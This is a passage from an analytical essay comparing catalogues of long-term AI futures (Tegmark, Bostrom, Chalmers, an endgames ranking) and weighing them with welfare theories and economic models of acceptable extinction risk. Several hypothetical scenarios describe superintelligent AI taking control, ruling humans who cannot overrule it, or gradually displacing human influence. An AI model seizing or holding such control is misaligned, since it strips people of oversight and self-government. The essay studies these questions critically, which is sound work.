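The benevolent dictator and the zookeeper share these features and differ in how the humans feel about their situation. Tegmark calls the dictator's Earth a "highly enriched zoo environment". Everyone there wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate or execute them, but they have no poverty or disease and can move between sectors devoted to learning, art, religion, parties or wildlife. If the residents came to hate it, the same world would count as a zoo. The descriptions therefore already include much of the judgment, and a reader who prefers the dictator to the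 zookeeper is mostly preferring contentment to misery.

One of Tegmark's worlds can also fit several of Chalmers's options at once. In the libertarian utopia, superintelligences own machine zones, upgraded and uploaded people live among robots in mixed zones, and other people live in human-only zones where life resembles today's but is richer. Some humans have integrated, some are inferior and some are isolated. Tegmark doubts this would last, because the machines would need nothing from humans and could gradually persuade them to sell their land, so the scenario may be a stage on the way to one of the others.

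Tegmark says his list isn't exhaustive. It leaves out the most ordinary future, in which people don't build superintelligence and science continues more slowly. In his scenarios without superintelligence, humanity abolishes property, lives in a police state, gives up modern technology or destroys itself.

The names of Tegmark's scenarios also don't indicate whether the AI is conscious, which matters greatly to him. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, his worst case is that humanity goes extinct and leaves behind AI with plenty of intelligence but no consciousness. That could happen as easily under "descendants", where the last humans might die proud of heirs that felt nothing, as under "conquerors".

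Grouping the scenarios into fewer categories loses even more detail. The consulting firm Innovation Vista sorts the twelve scenarios by whether superintelligence coexists with humans, never comes about, or follows their extinction. It treats self-destruction as the case in which nothing replaces humans. It lists both the zookeeper and the protector god as examples of friendly AI, although the humans kept by the zookeeper would disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Survey* has asked the public which scenarios they prefer, but their answers are only as informative as the descriptions they read.

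### Survival without success

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, and he sorted such disasters into four classes. A "bang" is sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", humans survive but can never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", advanced minds arise but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, for instance because one uploaded person takes over and imposes his own preferences. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization slowly loses the things people value until almost nothing of them remains.

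In 2013 he reorganized the classes around technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization has nearly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Human extinction happens before that stage. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches it, but in a dismal way that nobody can fix. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

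Only one of these four classes requires humans to die out before maturity, so humanity can survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. If ten billion people lived for a million years about as well as people in Denmark do today, and technology never advanced, Bostrom's scheme would classify this as permanent stagnation and therefore as an existential catastrophe. That will seem odd to people who judge a world by how its inhabitants live, since nearly everyone in this one does well by historical standards, but people who compare it with the far better or far more numerous lives that could have existed will see an enormous loss. They disagree about whether missing out on a possible good can make a pleasant world a catastrophe.

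The scheme is hard to apply while events are still unfolding. A dictatorship in its fiftieth year may look the same whether it will fall ten years later or last for ever, but only a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe. Words such as "desirable" and "dismal" also leave the main judgement to the reader. Two people could accept Bostrom's definitions and still disagree about whether kindly rule by an AI is a flawed realization or a success.

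### Futures worse than extinction

Bostrom's four classes don't separate vast suffering from other failures. A mature civilization that tortured trillions of minds would be a flawed realization, and so might one that wasted its resources on dull entertainment. Writers who think this difference is crucial use the term suffering risks, or s-risks, for risks of far more suffering than Earth has seen in its history. The victims could be humans, animals or digital minds. Tegmark gives a small-scale example in his libertarian utopia, where a vindictive person could legally copy an enemy's uploaded mind and torture the copy more intensely, and for longer, than any biological body could endure.

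The argument for ranking such futures below extinction is that a life can contain so much pain that it would be better for the person living it never to have existed. If nearly all lives in a future are like that, the future contains far more bad than good, while an empty one contains neither. Hope for something better is a good reason for survivors to endure temporary misery, but it doesn't apply if the misery is locked in.

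Mixed futures are harder to classify. If ten trillion minds flourished while ten billion suffered terribly without end, the suffering would exceed anything in history, so the outcome would count as an s-risk come true. Yet someone who subtracts total suffering from total happiness might rank this future near the top. A class defined by the amount of suffering can therefore overlap with one defined by how well most lives go.

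### A tree with twelve endings

A decision tree avoids some overlaps by dividing the possibilities one question at a time. *Plan B for Strong AI*, by the historian Michael Bess (2020), uses six nested questions. The first is whether a superintelligent machine is possible, and the second is whether humans will build one if it is. Bess says nobody knows the answer to the first for sure, though most researchers are confident that such a machine is possible. The tree also helps locate disagreements, since two people who make opposite predictions may differ only about an early question.

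*Ranking the endgames of AI development* (2025), an online essay, has eleven yes-or-no questions. The author wrote it after giving up the view that AI will either bring lasting happiness or kill everyone. The questions are whether:

- a disaster sets technology back so far that it hasn't recovered in 100 years;
- anyone builds an AI that outperforms all humans at every cognitive task people can do on a computer;
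- researchers solve alignment, so that an AI has a probability above 90% of keeping a given human preference in new situations;
- a slip in training reverses the sign of an aligned AI's goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what people want;
- AI gains control of the planet's resources and humans have no way to regain it;
- the AI serves only the people who built it;
- the population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after a takeover;
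- ten companies or fewer control the technology;
- more than half of people would, on reflection, rather be alive than dead;
- humans are better off on average than in 2025;
- society also values the welfare of animals and of AI systems that may be sentient.

The author then ranks twelve outcomes from best to worst.

| Rank | Outcome | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI eutopia | A few firms run aligned AI, society sets its values, and other sentient beings count |
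| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many people or groups control superintelligence |
| 3 | No ASI | Humanity can't build superintelligence or chooses not to |
| 4 | Semi-aligned ASI | Like the first outcome, but only humans benefit |
| 5 | ASI aligned to creators | A company or government has almost sole control |
| 6 | Misaligned AI without takeover | The AI has the wrong aims but doesn't seize control |
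| 7 | AI takeover with positive externalities | AI rules and humans do well |
| 8 | AI tyranny | AI rules and humans live worse than today |
| 9 | Major catastrophe | A disaster destroys much of civilization |
| 10 | Everyone dies | AI sets out to kill all humans |
| 11 | S-risk | AI creates a world in which people would rather be dead |
| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximizes human suffering |

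"ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The author calls the ranking a personal preference and says it follows a largely utilitarian standard, which here means estimating how good life is for the average person. The author also admits that the last outcome is extremely unlikely.

That standard alone doesn't produce the ranking. It can't place extinction above or below a miserable world, because there is no average person once everyone is dead. It also leaves out animals, though their treatment separates the first outcome from the fourth. The author marks the fourth down because factory farms could continue, but they could also continue under the third. If the worry is that superintelligence would make factory farming larger or harder to end, the author needs to say so.

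The fifth and seventh places are even harder to defend by this standard. In the fifth outcome, AI serves its creators, so people's quality of life depends on who those creators are, and they could be cruel. In the seventh, the results for humans are good by definition. Someone who cares only about the average person's quality of life should therefore prefer the seventh, unless most of the likely creators would treat people even better. The author may also value human control for its own sake, which would explain the order but goes beyond the declared standard.

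Yes-or-no questions should make the classes exclusive and exhaustive if the answers are clear for every world, but the author concedes that for many worlds they aren't. A world where a pandemic killed all humans would meet the definition of a major catastrophe and rank ninth, while one where an AI killed them all would rank tenth. A 99.9% fall in population also counts as everyone dying, although about eight million people might remain.

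The test for a life worth living has a similar problem. If 51% of people wanted to live and 49% would rather be dead, the world would pass, and it might rank eighth instead of eleventh. Since this test covers only humans, a world of happy people and countless suffering digital minds could rank fourth, even though it would be among the worst possible by the usual definition of an s-risk.

The tree also mixes events with lasting states. A commenter pointed out that people might recover from a major catastrophe, and that a misaligned AI that holds off from taking over might not do so for long. The author agreed that the catastrophe was an outlier and explained that the outcomes only need to dominate the next few centuries. This is a reasonable limit for a forecast, but it weakens the ranking, because a disaster that delays progress by 150 years and leads to a wiser civilization may be better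 than a comfortable tyranny that never ends.

Some writers plot outcomes on a chart instead of ranking them. Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 26 futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. A chart can show that a world does well on one measure and badly on the other, which a single ranking would hide. Globaia reaches its total of 34 "plausible AI futures" by adding eight routes to an AI takeover, but a route isn't a separate end state. Globaia also says that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. That proportion depends on which scenarios the compilers included, so it doesn't show that a loss of control is more likely.

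### What a good outcome might be

People agree more easily about disasters than about what would make a future good. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) therefore focuses on success and groups hopeful proposals into five clusters.

In the first, abundance makes cooperation more attractive than conflict. If AI multiplies everyone's wealth, a slightly bigger share is not worth a war. AI agents could also find partners, negotiate deals and check that people keep them, with little effort. This works only if defence takes fewer resources than attack. Most people must also care about how much they have rather than whether they have more than others, because abundance can't give everyone the highest status.

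Under liberal pluralism, nobody may impose an idea of the good life on everyone else, not even a superintelligence that is sure it knows best. Communities may live very differently as long as their members can leave. However, some authority has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave that authority's jurisdiction. The right also would not protect digital minds designed never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going.

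In waypoint futures, people put off permanent choices until they have had more time to think. In a cosmic bargain, humans accept a limited part of the universe in return for safety within it. This requires a superintelligence to keep its word to a much weaker party. People would have little reason to trust the promise unless they could read the superintelligence's mind, and if they could read it well enough to be sure, they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the bargain. In the remaining cluster, AI works out what people would want on reflection and helps to bring it about.

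The essay presents these five clusters as options that people can combine. For example, people could pass through a waypoint, agree on a bargain, and then live as liberal pluralists in their part of the universe. Because the clusters can be combined, they are useful for designing a future but hard to rank against one another.

It also distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a process, which it calls a generator. A cosmic bargain fixes the shape of the future, so it succeeds only if that shape comes about. Liberal pluralism sets conditions and leaves the result to the people who live under them. They might create a thousand cultures, or all freely choose the same one, so pluralism has no single place on a list of end states.

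With a process, people don't need to know in advance what to aim for, and they can correct mistakes as they go. But a process still involves commitments, since a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent, or at least very hard to change. The essay suggests constitutions as a partial answer because people can amend them with broad agreement, but it notes that a rule can become so hard to change that it's effectively permanent.

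Its main criticism is that most visions don't explain the transition. They describe a stable world and skip the period when AI is advancing quickly, institutions aren't ready, and it isn't settled who will hold power. The promise of abundance could even set off a final struggle among governments and companies to secure their positions before the new order sets in. This criticism applies equally to Tegmark's scenarios and to the endgames tree. Knowing which world on the list is best isn't enough to know whether trying to reach it is wise.

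The essay also argues that many disputes about the ideal future are about facts rather than values. People who fear that anyone with AI could build a terrible weapon tend to accept more concentrated power, while people who fear permanent dictatorship want power spread widely. New evidence about whether attack or defence will have the advantage could change both groups' minds, even if their values stayed the same.

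### Seven test cases

The criteria for a good outcome are easier to compare when they are applied to the same set of worlds. The seven worlds below are hypothetical, and they are not listed in order of desirability or likelihood.

1. Shared abundance. People build superintelligence, and it serves the public. Many people and institutions hold power and wealth.
2. Benevolent AI rule. A superintelligence governs, and humans can't remove or overrule it. They live very well.
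3. Rule by a few. Superintelligence obeys a small group of people. The group provides for everyone, and nobody can remove it.
4. Gradual loss of influence. Companies, governments and households hand one task after another to AI. Nobody seizes power and output soars, but human decisions slowly cease to affect what happens.
5. Flourishing successors. Humans die out peacefully. Digital minds with rich lives inherit the future.
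6. No superintelligence. Humanity doesn't build it. Science and the economy continue to advance at a slower pace.
7. Extinction without successors. A war, a disease, an AI system or something else destroys humanity. Nothing that can live well follows.

Some of the names contain praise, and the descriptions include assumptions about things that would be uncertain in real life. The second case assumes that the AI's rule is good for people, and the fifth assumes that the digital minds are conscious. These assumptions make it possible to ask, for example, whether permanent rule by an AI would be objectionable even if everyone lived well, but they aren't evidence that such a ruler would be kind.

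The next table places each case in the catalogues. The column for Bostrom uses his 2013 classes.

| Test case | Chalmers | Tegmark | Bostrom | Endgames tree | Positive visions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared abundance | Inferiority in ability, or integration | Nearest to enslaved god, under public control | No catastrophe | 1, 2 or 4 | Abundance, perhaps with pluralism |
| 2. Benevolent AI rule | Inferiority | Benevolent dictator or protector god | Disputed | 7 | Possible result of extrapolated preferences |
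| 3. Rule by a few | No clear place | Enslaved god | Disputed | 5 | None |
| 4. Gradual loss of influence | Inferiority or isolation | Late stage of libertarian utopia | Perhaps flawed realization | 7 or 8 | None |
| 5. Flourishing successors | Extinction | Descendants | Not necessarily a catastrophe | 10 if humans die out within a century | Left out |
| 6. No superintelligence | Outside the list | No clear place | No catastrophe unless progress stops too early | 3 | Waypoint, if temporary |
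| 7. Extinction without successors | Extinction | Self-destruction, or conquerors without consciousness | Human extinction | 9 or 10 | None |

Benevolent AI rule and rule by a few are "disputed" under Bostrom's scheme because their classification depends on whether a permanent loss of self-government counts as a drastic loss of potential. Gradual loss of influence is hard to classify with the tree. It meets the tree's definition of a takeover, because AI ends up with the planet's resources and humans can't get them back, but nobody seizes control.

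The catalogues differ most on how to classify a world where humans die out and their successors flourish. Chalmers's list puts it in the same class as a massacre, while Tegmark has a separate scenario for a graceful human exit. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, which would survive in digital form. In the tree, this outcome ranks tenth if the human population falls by more than 99.9% within a century of AI gaining control. It could rank seventh if people had few children and took three centuries to die out. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* leaves such futures out because people disagree too deeply about whether they are good.

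## Welfare as a criterion: whose lives go well, and how well

People who care only about welfare can disagree about the fifth test case, in which humans die out peacefully and digital minds with rich lives inherit the future. Some would rank it first of the seven, others below extinction. They may differ on what makes a life go well, whose lives count, or how to combine many lives into one judgement.

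### What makes a life good for the one who lives it

Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to useful for getting something else. Money, for example, is useful only because it can buy things such as medicine or free time. Being good is also different from being good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Likewise, a galaxy full of brilliant machines might be magnificent without being good for anyone.

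Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into the three types Derek Parfit described in 1984, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader scheme. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils that person's desires. On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement.

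The hedonist Jeremy Bentham valued pleasures by their intensity and duration. A standard objection is that, if he was right, a long enough life as an oyster that feels only faint pleasure would be better than eighty years as a human, yet many people would never choose the oyster's life, however long. The objection would matter in practice if engineers could build minds to order, because the most efficient way to produce welfare might then be to cover planets with computers running trillions of simple minds, all enjoying the same faint pleasure.

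John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind, so no amount of an oyster's pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. His critics answer that if nobility makes a pleasure better, something besides pleasantness matters, and Mill has abandoned hedonism. Some hedonists accept that an oyster that lived long enough would have a better life than a human.

Another thought experiment counts against any theory on which only experiences matter. Suppose a machine could give people the experience of writing a great novel or raising a family while they lay in a tank. Many say they would refuse to spend their lives in it, which suggests that they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were. But they might refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the lives they have.

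Desire theories explain the refusal easily, since people in the tank don't get what they wanted. Their weakness is that a superintelligence could satisfy everyone either by giving them what they want or by making them want what they already have. A desire theorist can exclude engineered desires, but parents and advertisers shape desires too, and it is hard to say when such influence goes too far. An objective list avoids this problem because friendship stays on it even if people stop caring about friends. But a life could then count as excellent even if the person living it finds it tedious.

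### A world with nothing left to do

These theories imply different judgments of a world where machines do everything worth doing, the subject of Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this world with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, in which scarcity and illness remain but society handles them better. In Bostrom's deep utopia, technology has eliminated such problems.

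Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* explains its distinction between two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, effort outside work is pointless too. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit new skills directly into their brains, so nobody would need to train or study.

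A hedonist has little reason to worry about deep redundancy if people enjoy it. For a desire theorist, it depends on what people want. If machines cure cancer, that satisfies people who wanted it to be curable but not those who wanted to discover the cure themselves. A list theorist who values achievement has to count a loss, though other items on the list might improve. Some activities would keep their point because it matters who does them. A friend in hospital, for example, would probably prefer a visit from the person to one from a robot sent on their behalf.

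Bostrom is optimistic, mainly for two reasons. Such lives could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for a lack of purpose, and AI could set people engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. A challenge can be worthwhile even when it is unnecessary, as a marathon is for a runner who could cover the distance faster by car.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz would not be satisfied with this, because on his theory a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and he offers a theory of meaning on which that can be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. Without a way to weigh them, nobody can show that deep utopia would be better than a slightly less perfect world that still needed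 people. Comparing deep utopia with the present world is much easier, because many children now die before they can achieve anything.

Another *Book Review*, on GreaterWrong, argues that Bostrom judges the future by the values of academics in today's rich Western societies. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and anyone who lived for millions of years might come to feel differently about it. This is a good reason not to treat the need for purpose as permanent. But if people's values can change that much, their contentment in utopia is weaker evidence that utopia is good for them, particularly if the AI running it has helped to change their values.

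### Whose welfare counts

A moral patient is a being whose welfare counts for its own sake. Nearly everyone counts all living people as moral patients, but people disagree much more about animals, digital minds and people who don't exist yet.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that one theory of welfare applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. Others think humans and animals need separate theories. Either way, counting animals makes a large difference to total welfare, since people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Test case 6, in which humanity never builds superintelligence, looks pleasant if only humans count, but it could look terrible if animals count too, most farmed animals lead lives worse than no life at all, and farming continues for thousands of years.

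Whether digital minds can be moral patients depends partly on which theory of welfare is correct. If only pleasure and pain matter, a digital mind has to feel something to have welfare. If satisfied desires matter, a system that pursued goals of its own might have welfare even if it felt nothing, provided its goals were real desires. Many people reject that conclusion because they think nothing can be good for a being that has no experiences.

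Chalmers argues that digital minds could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. She would behave as before and keep saying that nothing had changed. It would be odd if her experience faded without her noticing, and just as odd if it vanished when surgeons replaced one particular neuron. If her experience survived until every neuron had been replaced, a mind made of chips could be conscious.

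Sceptics reply that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and that consciousness may depend on the chemistry of living bodies. But a simulation of a calculator does calculate. The dispute is therefore about whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as with arithmetic, or only represent it, as with rain, and no accepted test can decide this. Asking the machines wouldn't help much, because a system trained on human writing learns to describe feelings whether or not it has any.

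Mistakes about whether digital minds are conscious could be enormous in either direction. If people wrongly believed that their digital successors were conscious, the fifth test case would be Tegmark's worst case, a future of machines that feel nothing. Or people might create trillions of digital minds and make them suffer, wrongly believing that they felt nothing. The number of minds would also be uncertain, because it isn't obvious whether one program running on a thousand computers produces a thousand lives or one life repeated a thousand times.

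### Four ways of adding up lives

Even people who agree about how well each individual life goes can disagree about which future is best. The invented figures below show why. They assume that digital minds count, that animals do not, and that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average lifetime score of 20. A life scores above zero if it is worth living. The middle column could represent a population of ten billion over 10,000 years, with each person living for a century.

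| | Flourishing successors | No superintelligence | Extinction without successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives | 1,000 trillion | 1 trillion | None |
| Score of a good life | 40 | 50 | – |
| Share of bad lives, scoring −50 each | 0.1% | 1% | – |
| Total future welfare | 39,910 trillion | 49 trillion | 0 |
| Average of all lives, past and future | 40 | 46 | 20 |
| Number of bad future lives | 1 trillion | 10 billion | None |

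On the total view, the best future is the one with the most total welfare. The successors come first by a wide margin, followed by the future without superintelligence and then extinction. The successors are so numerous that they would come first even if there were only a one in 800 chance that they were conscious. Counting animals could change the rest of the order. If farming continued at its present scale for 10,000 years and each animal's life scored −0.1, the future without superintelligence would have a negative total and rank below extinction.

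Parfit's best-known objection to the total view is that it implies a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers accept it. Others try to avoid it by counting a life as making the world better only if it scores above some level. If that level is 45 in the example, each successor makes the world slightly worse, and the successors fall from first place to last. But this reply also has the awkward implication that a future full of people who are glad to be alive can be worse than a future with no people.

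The average view ranks the outcome without superintelligence first and the successors second. This view avoids the repugnant conclusion but makes the value of the future depend on how well people lived long ago. If the average score of past lives were 60 instead of 20, extinction would rank first, because any further lives would lower the average. It is hard to believe that whether humanity should continue could depend on discoveries about how happy ancient farmers were.

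Person-affecting views count only benefits and harms to particular people, usually those alive now. Extinction ranks last if war or disease kills those people. The other two futures could be about equal, because the people now alive lose nothing if later generations choose to have few children. The future with successors might even rank first if the successors cured the last humans' diseases. The successors' own good lives don't add anything, since nobody would be worse off if those minds had never existed.

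The same reasoning seems to permit creating a trillion minds in agony, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed either. Many defenders respond that a bad life counts against creating someone but a good life doesn't count in favour. In the example, the successors' trillion bad lives would then count, but their far more numerous good ones would not. Another difficulty is that large choices change who will exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, notes that almost any major decision leads to different sperm fertilizing different eggs. If so, a policy that ruins the climate in 2200 harms almost no particular person born after it, as long as their lives are still worth living.

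If preventing suffering matters most, the ranking is the reverse of the total view's. Extinction ranks best because no bad lives follow it. The future with successors ranks worst because it contains a hundred times as many bad lives as a future without superintelligence, although a smaller proportion of its lives are bad. Even if all of the roughly eight billion deaths in an extinction were agonizing, either alternative would contain more bad lives than that.

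In its strict form, this view implies that an empty universe is better than a paradise in which one person has a headache. A milder form gives suffering extra weight, and the ranking depends on how much. If suffering counts 200 times as much as happiness, the successors come first, extinction second and no superintelligence last. If it counts 1,000 times as much, extinction comes first and the successors last. The view doesn't justify trying to cause extinction, since a failed attempt could cause terrible suffering and leave the survivors in a more brutal world.

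### How much risk unlimited wealth would justify

People may not be able to choose directly between the futures in these examples, and may instead have to accept some risk of extinction for a chance of abundance. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses economists' standard tools to calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking.

His calculation starts from the value of a year of life. Americans' spending on safety suggests that they value a year at about $250,000, while the average person consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones then assumes that the welfare a person gets from consumption c in a year is:

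u(c) = a + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Consumption, c, is set to 1 at today's level, and being dead scores zero. The constant a sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, the formula becomes a − 1/c. Since a year of life today has to be worth 6, a must be 7. Someone who consumed ten times as much would then score 6.9, and the score approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit.

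Unlimited wealth would therefore raise welfare only from 6 to 7. A gamble that offers it is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 7 is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is one in seven, or about 14%. In general, the limit is 1/(1 + v(γ − 1)), where v is the value of a year of life. If γ is 3, the limit is about 8%. If γ is 1, the welfare formula becomes a logarithm, which has no ceiling, and the gamble is worth taking at any risk short of certain death, a result Jones finds unappealing.

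These figures compare infinite wealth with an economy that never grows. Jones's own limits are lower, because he assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI and so bring people part of the way to the ceiling anyway. He also discounts future welfare by 1% a year, before allowing for mortality. His results are:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
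|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In a simpler model, Jones lets society decide how long to run a dangerous AI that raises consumption by 10% a year. If each year brings a 1% risk of extinction and γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but there would be a one in three chance that everybody dies. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start the AI, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones made up both risk figures, so the model shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, not how long society should actually run such an AI.

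People with different incomes would also choose differently. With γ at 2 and no other growth, someone who consumes half the average could accept a 29% risk in return for infinite wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 7%. A single decision for the whole world would be too cautious for some people and too risky for others, even if they all agreed on the facts.

Welfare may not have a ceiling. Economists estimate γ from how people behave with today's money and goods. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people of modest means, but argued that advanced technology might convert resources into welfare in new ways, for example by greatly expanding people's minds. Jones's curve can't rule this out, but it does show that having more of what money can buy now is a poor reason to accept a serious risk of extinction.

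### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's table, halving the death rate makes far more difference than replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth, except when γ is close to 1. He assumes that AI might cut the yearly risk of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra wealth makes each year only slightly better before reaching the ceiling, but that ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years, because in his model a year in a person's second century is worth as much as a year in the first. With γ at 2, his formula implies that halving the death rate alone would justify a risk of about 26%, compared with 7.1% for infinite wealth alone.

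The effect becomes extreme if later generations count for nearly as much as the present one. When Jones lowers the discount rate and keeps γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate constant in this case, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. Someone who adds up total welfare without discounting should then accept a risk of up to 50%.

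This result depends on the world having room for the extra people. If it could support only a fixed population, longer lives would require fewer births. The total number of years lived would stay the same, so on the total view longer lives would bring no gain unless they were also better. People now alive would still benefit from an extra century of life, whatever happened to the birth rate.

Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all his limits. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous.

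Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of a pause. He later found an error in his code and reported that correcting it makes a pause the recommended choice in some cases where it had not been. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies massive investment in safety, and that in some cases a typical person would prefer not to develop the technology. If spending can reduce the risk, it is more useful to compare safer and riskier ways of building AI, since a benefit that could justify a 26% risk doesn't justify taking that risk when a 5% risk is available.

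### The same question for two populations

Bostrom has considered when to develop very advanced technology with the welfare of two different populations in mind. In *Astronomical Waste*, he counts everyone who could ever live. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that computers built around each could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century. It could support only about 10²³ biological humans at a time, so the estimate depends heavily on whether digital minds have moral status. Even counting only biological humans, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

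Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

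The argument assumes that these future lives would be worth living, that it is good to create them, and that welfare in the distant future counts about as much as welfare now. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but even at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count less than a twenty-thousandth as much as one today. Lives in much of the supercluster would come far later than that, since even light would take tens of millions of years to get there. Many philosophers reply that it is arbitrary to care less about pain because it happens later. Someone who accepts this reply can still reject the total view and deny that anyone loses by never being born.

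Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. The average person can expect about 40 more years. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase people's expected lifespan as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%.

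This threshold depends heavily on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares only launching now with never launching, but people could wait while researchers make the technology safer. The next table shows how long they should wait, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to those in the row above.

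| Assumption | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth a little less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

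In this model, about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, but the wait lowers the risk for everyone else. Waiting stops being worthwhile when these effects balance. In the first row, they balance when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If people waited ten more years, it would fall to about 7%. For people now alive, according to the model, that reduction doesn't justify the extra deaths, but by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* it would justify a delay of more than a hundred million years.

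The two papers are consistent. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and should put more emphasis on speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to the later paper's exclusive focus on people alive today, which he finds very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom acknowledges that he left future generations for another paper, which he might never write, and that his analysis doesn't establish which timing is best overall.

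People who share the model's focus on the living can also criticize it. A footnote allows the risk to represent the share of humanity that would die instead of the chance that everyone does. Killing 96% of people so that the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the model. Bostrom could reply, correctly, that a gamble which gives everyone the same chance is fairer than selecting victims. But that reply relies on fairness, which the model leaves out, and it doesn't explain why people who would refuse the gamble should have to take part.

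Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would strengthen the case for waiting. He suggests that if researchers were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, people might sensibly wait 50 years, because the risk of dying in that time would be lower than the risk of dying in ten years today. His estimates of how long to wait therefore depend on a medical forecast as well as a forecast about AI.

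People alive today don't all have the same interests either. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the best date forward. If about seventy years make a full life, the best date would instead be later, because the young would stand to lose far more than the old could gain. He rejects the idea of a full life and thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which suggests that they still valued their time highly.

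Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully. Like Amodei, he thinks extra time is most useful once researchers can study the systems that worry them, and he expects those systems to help with the research. But he warns that a temporary ban could become permanent, and he doesn't treat the model as an argument for any particular policy.

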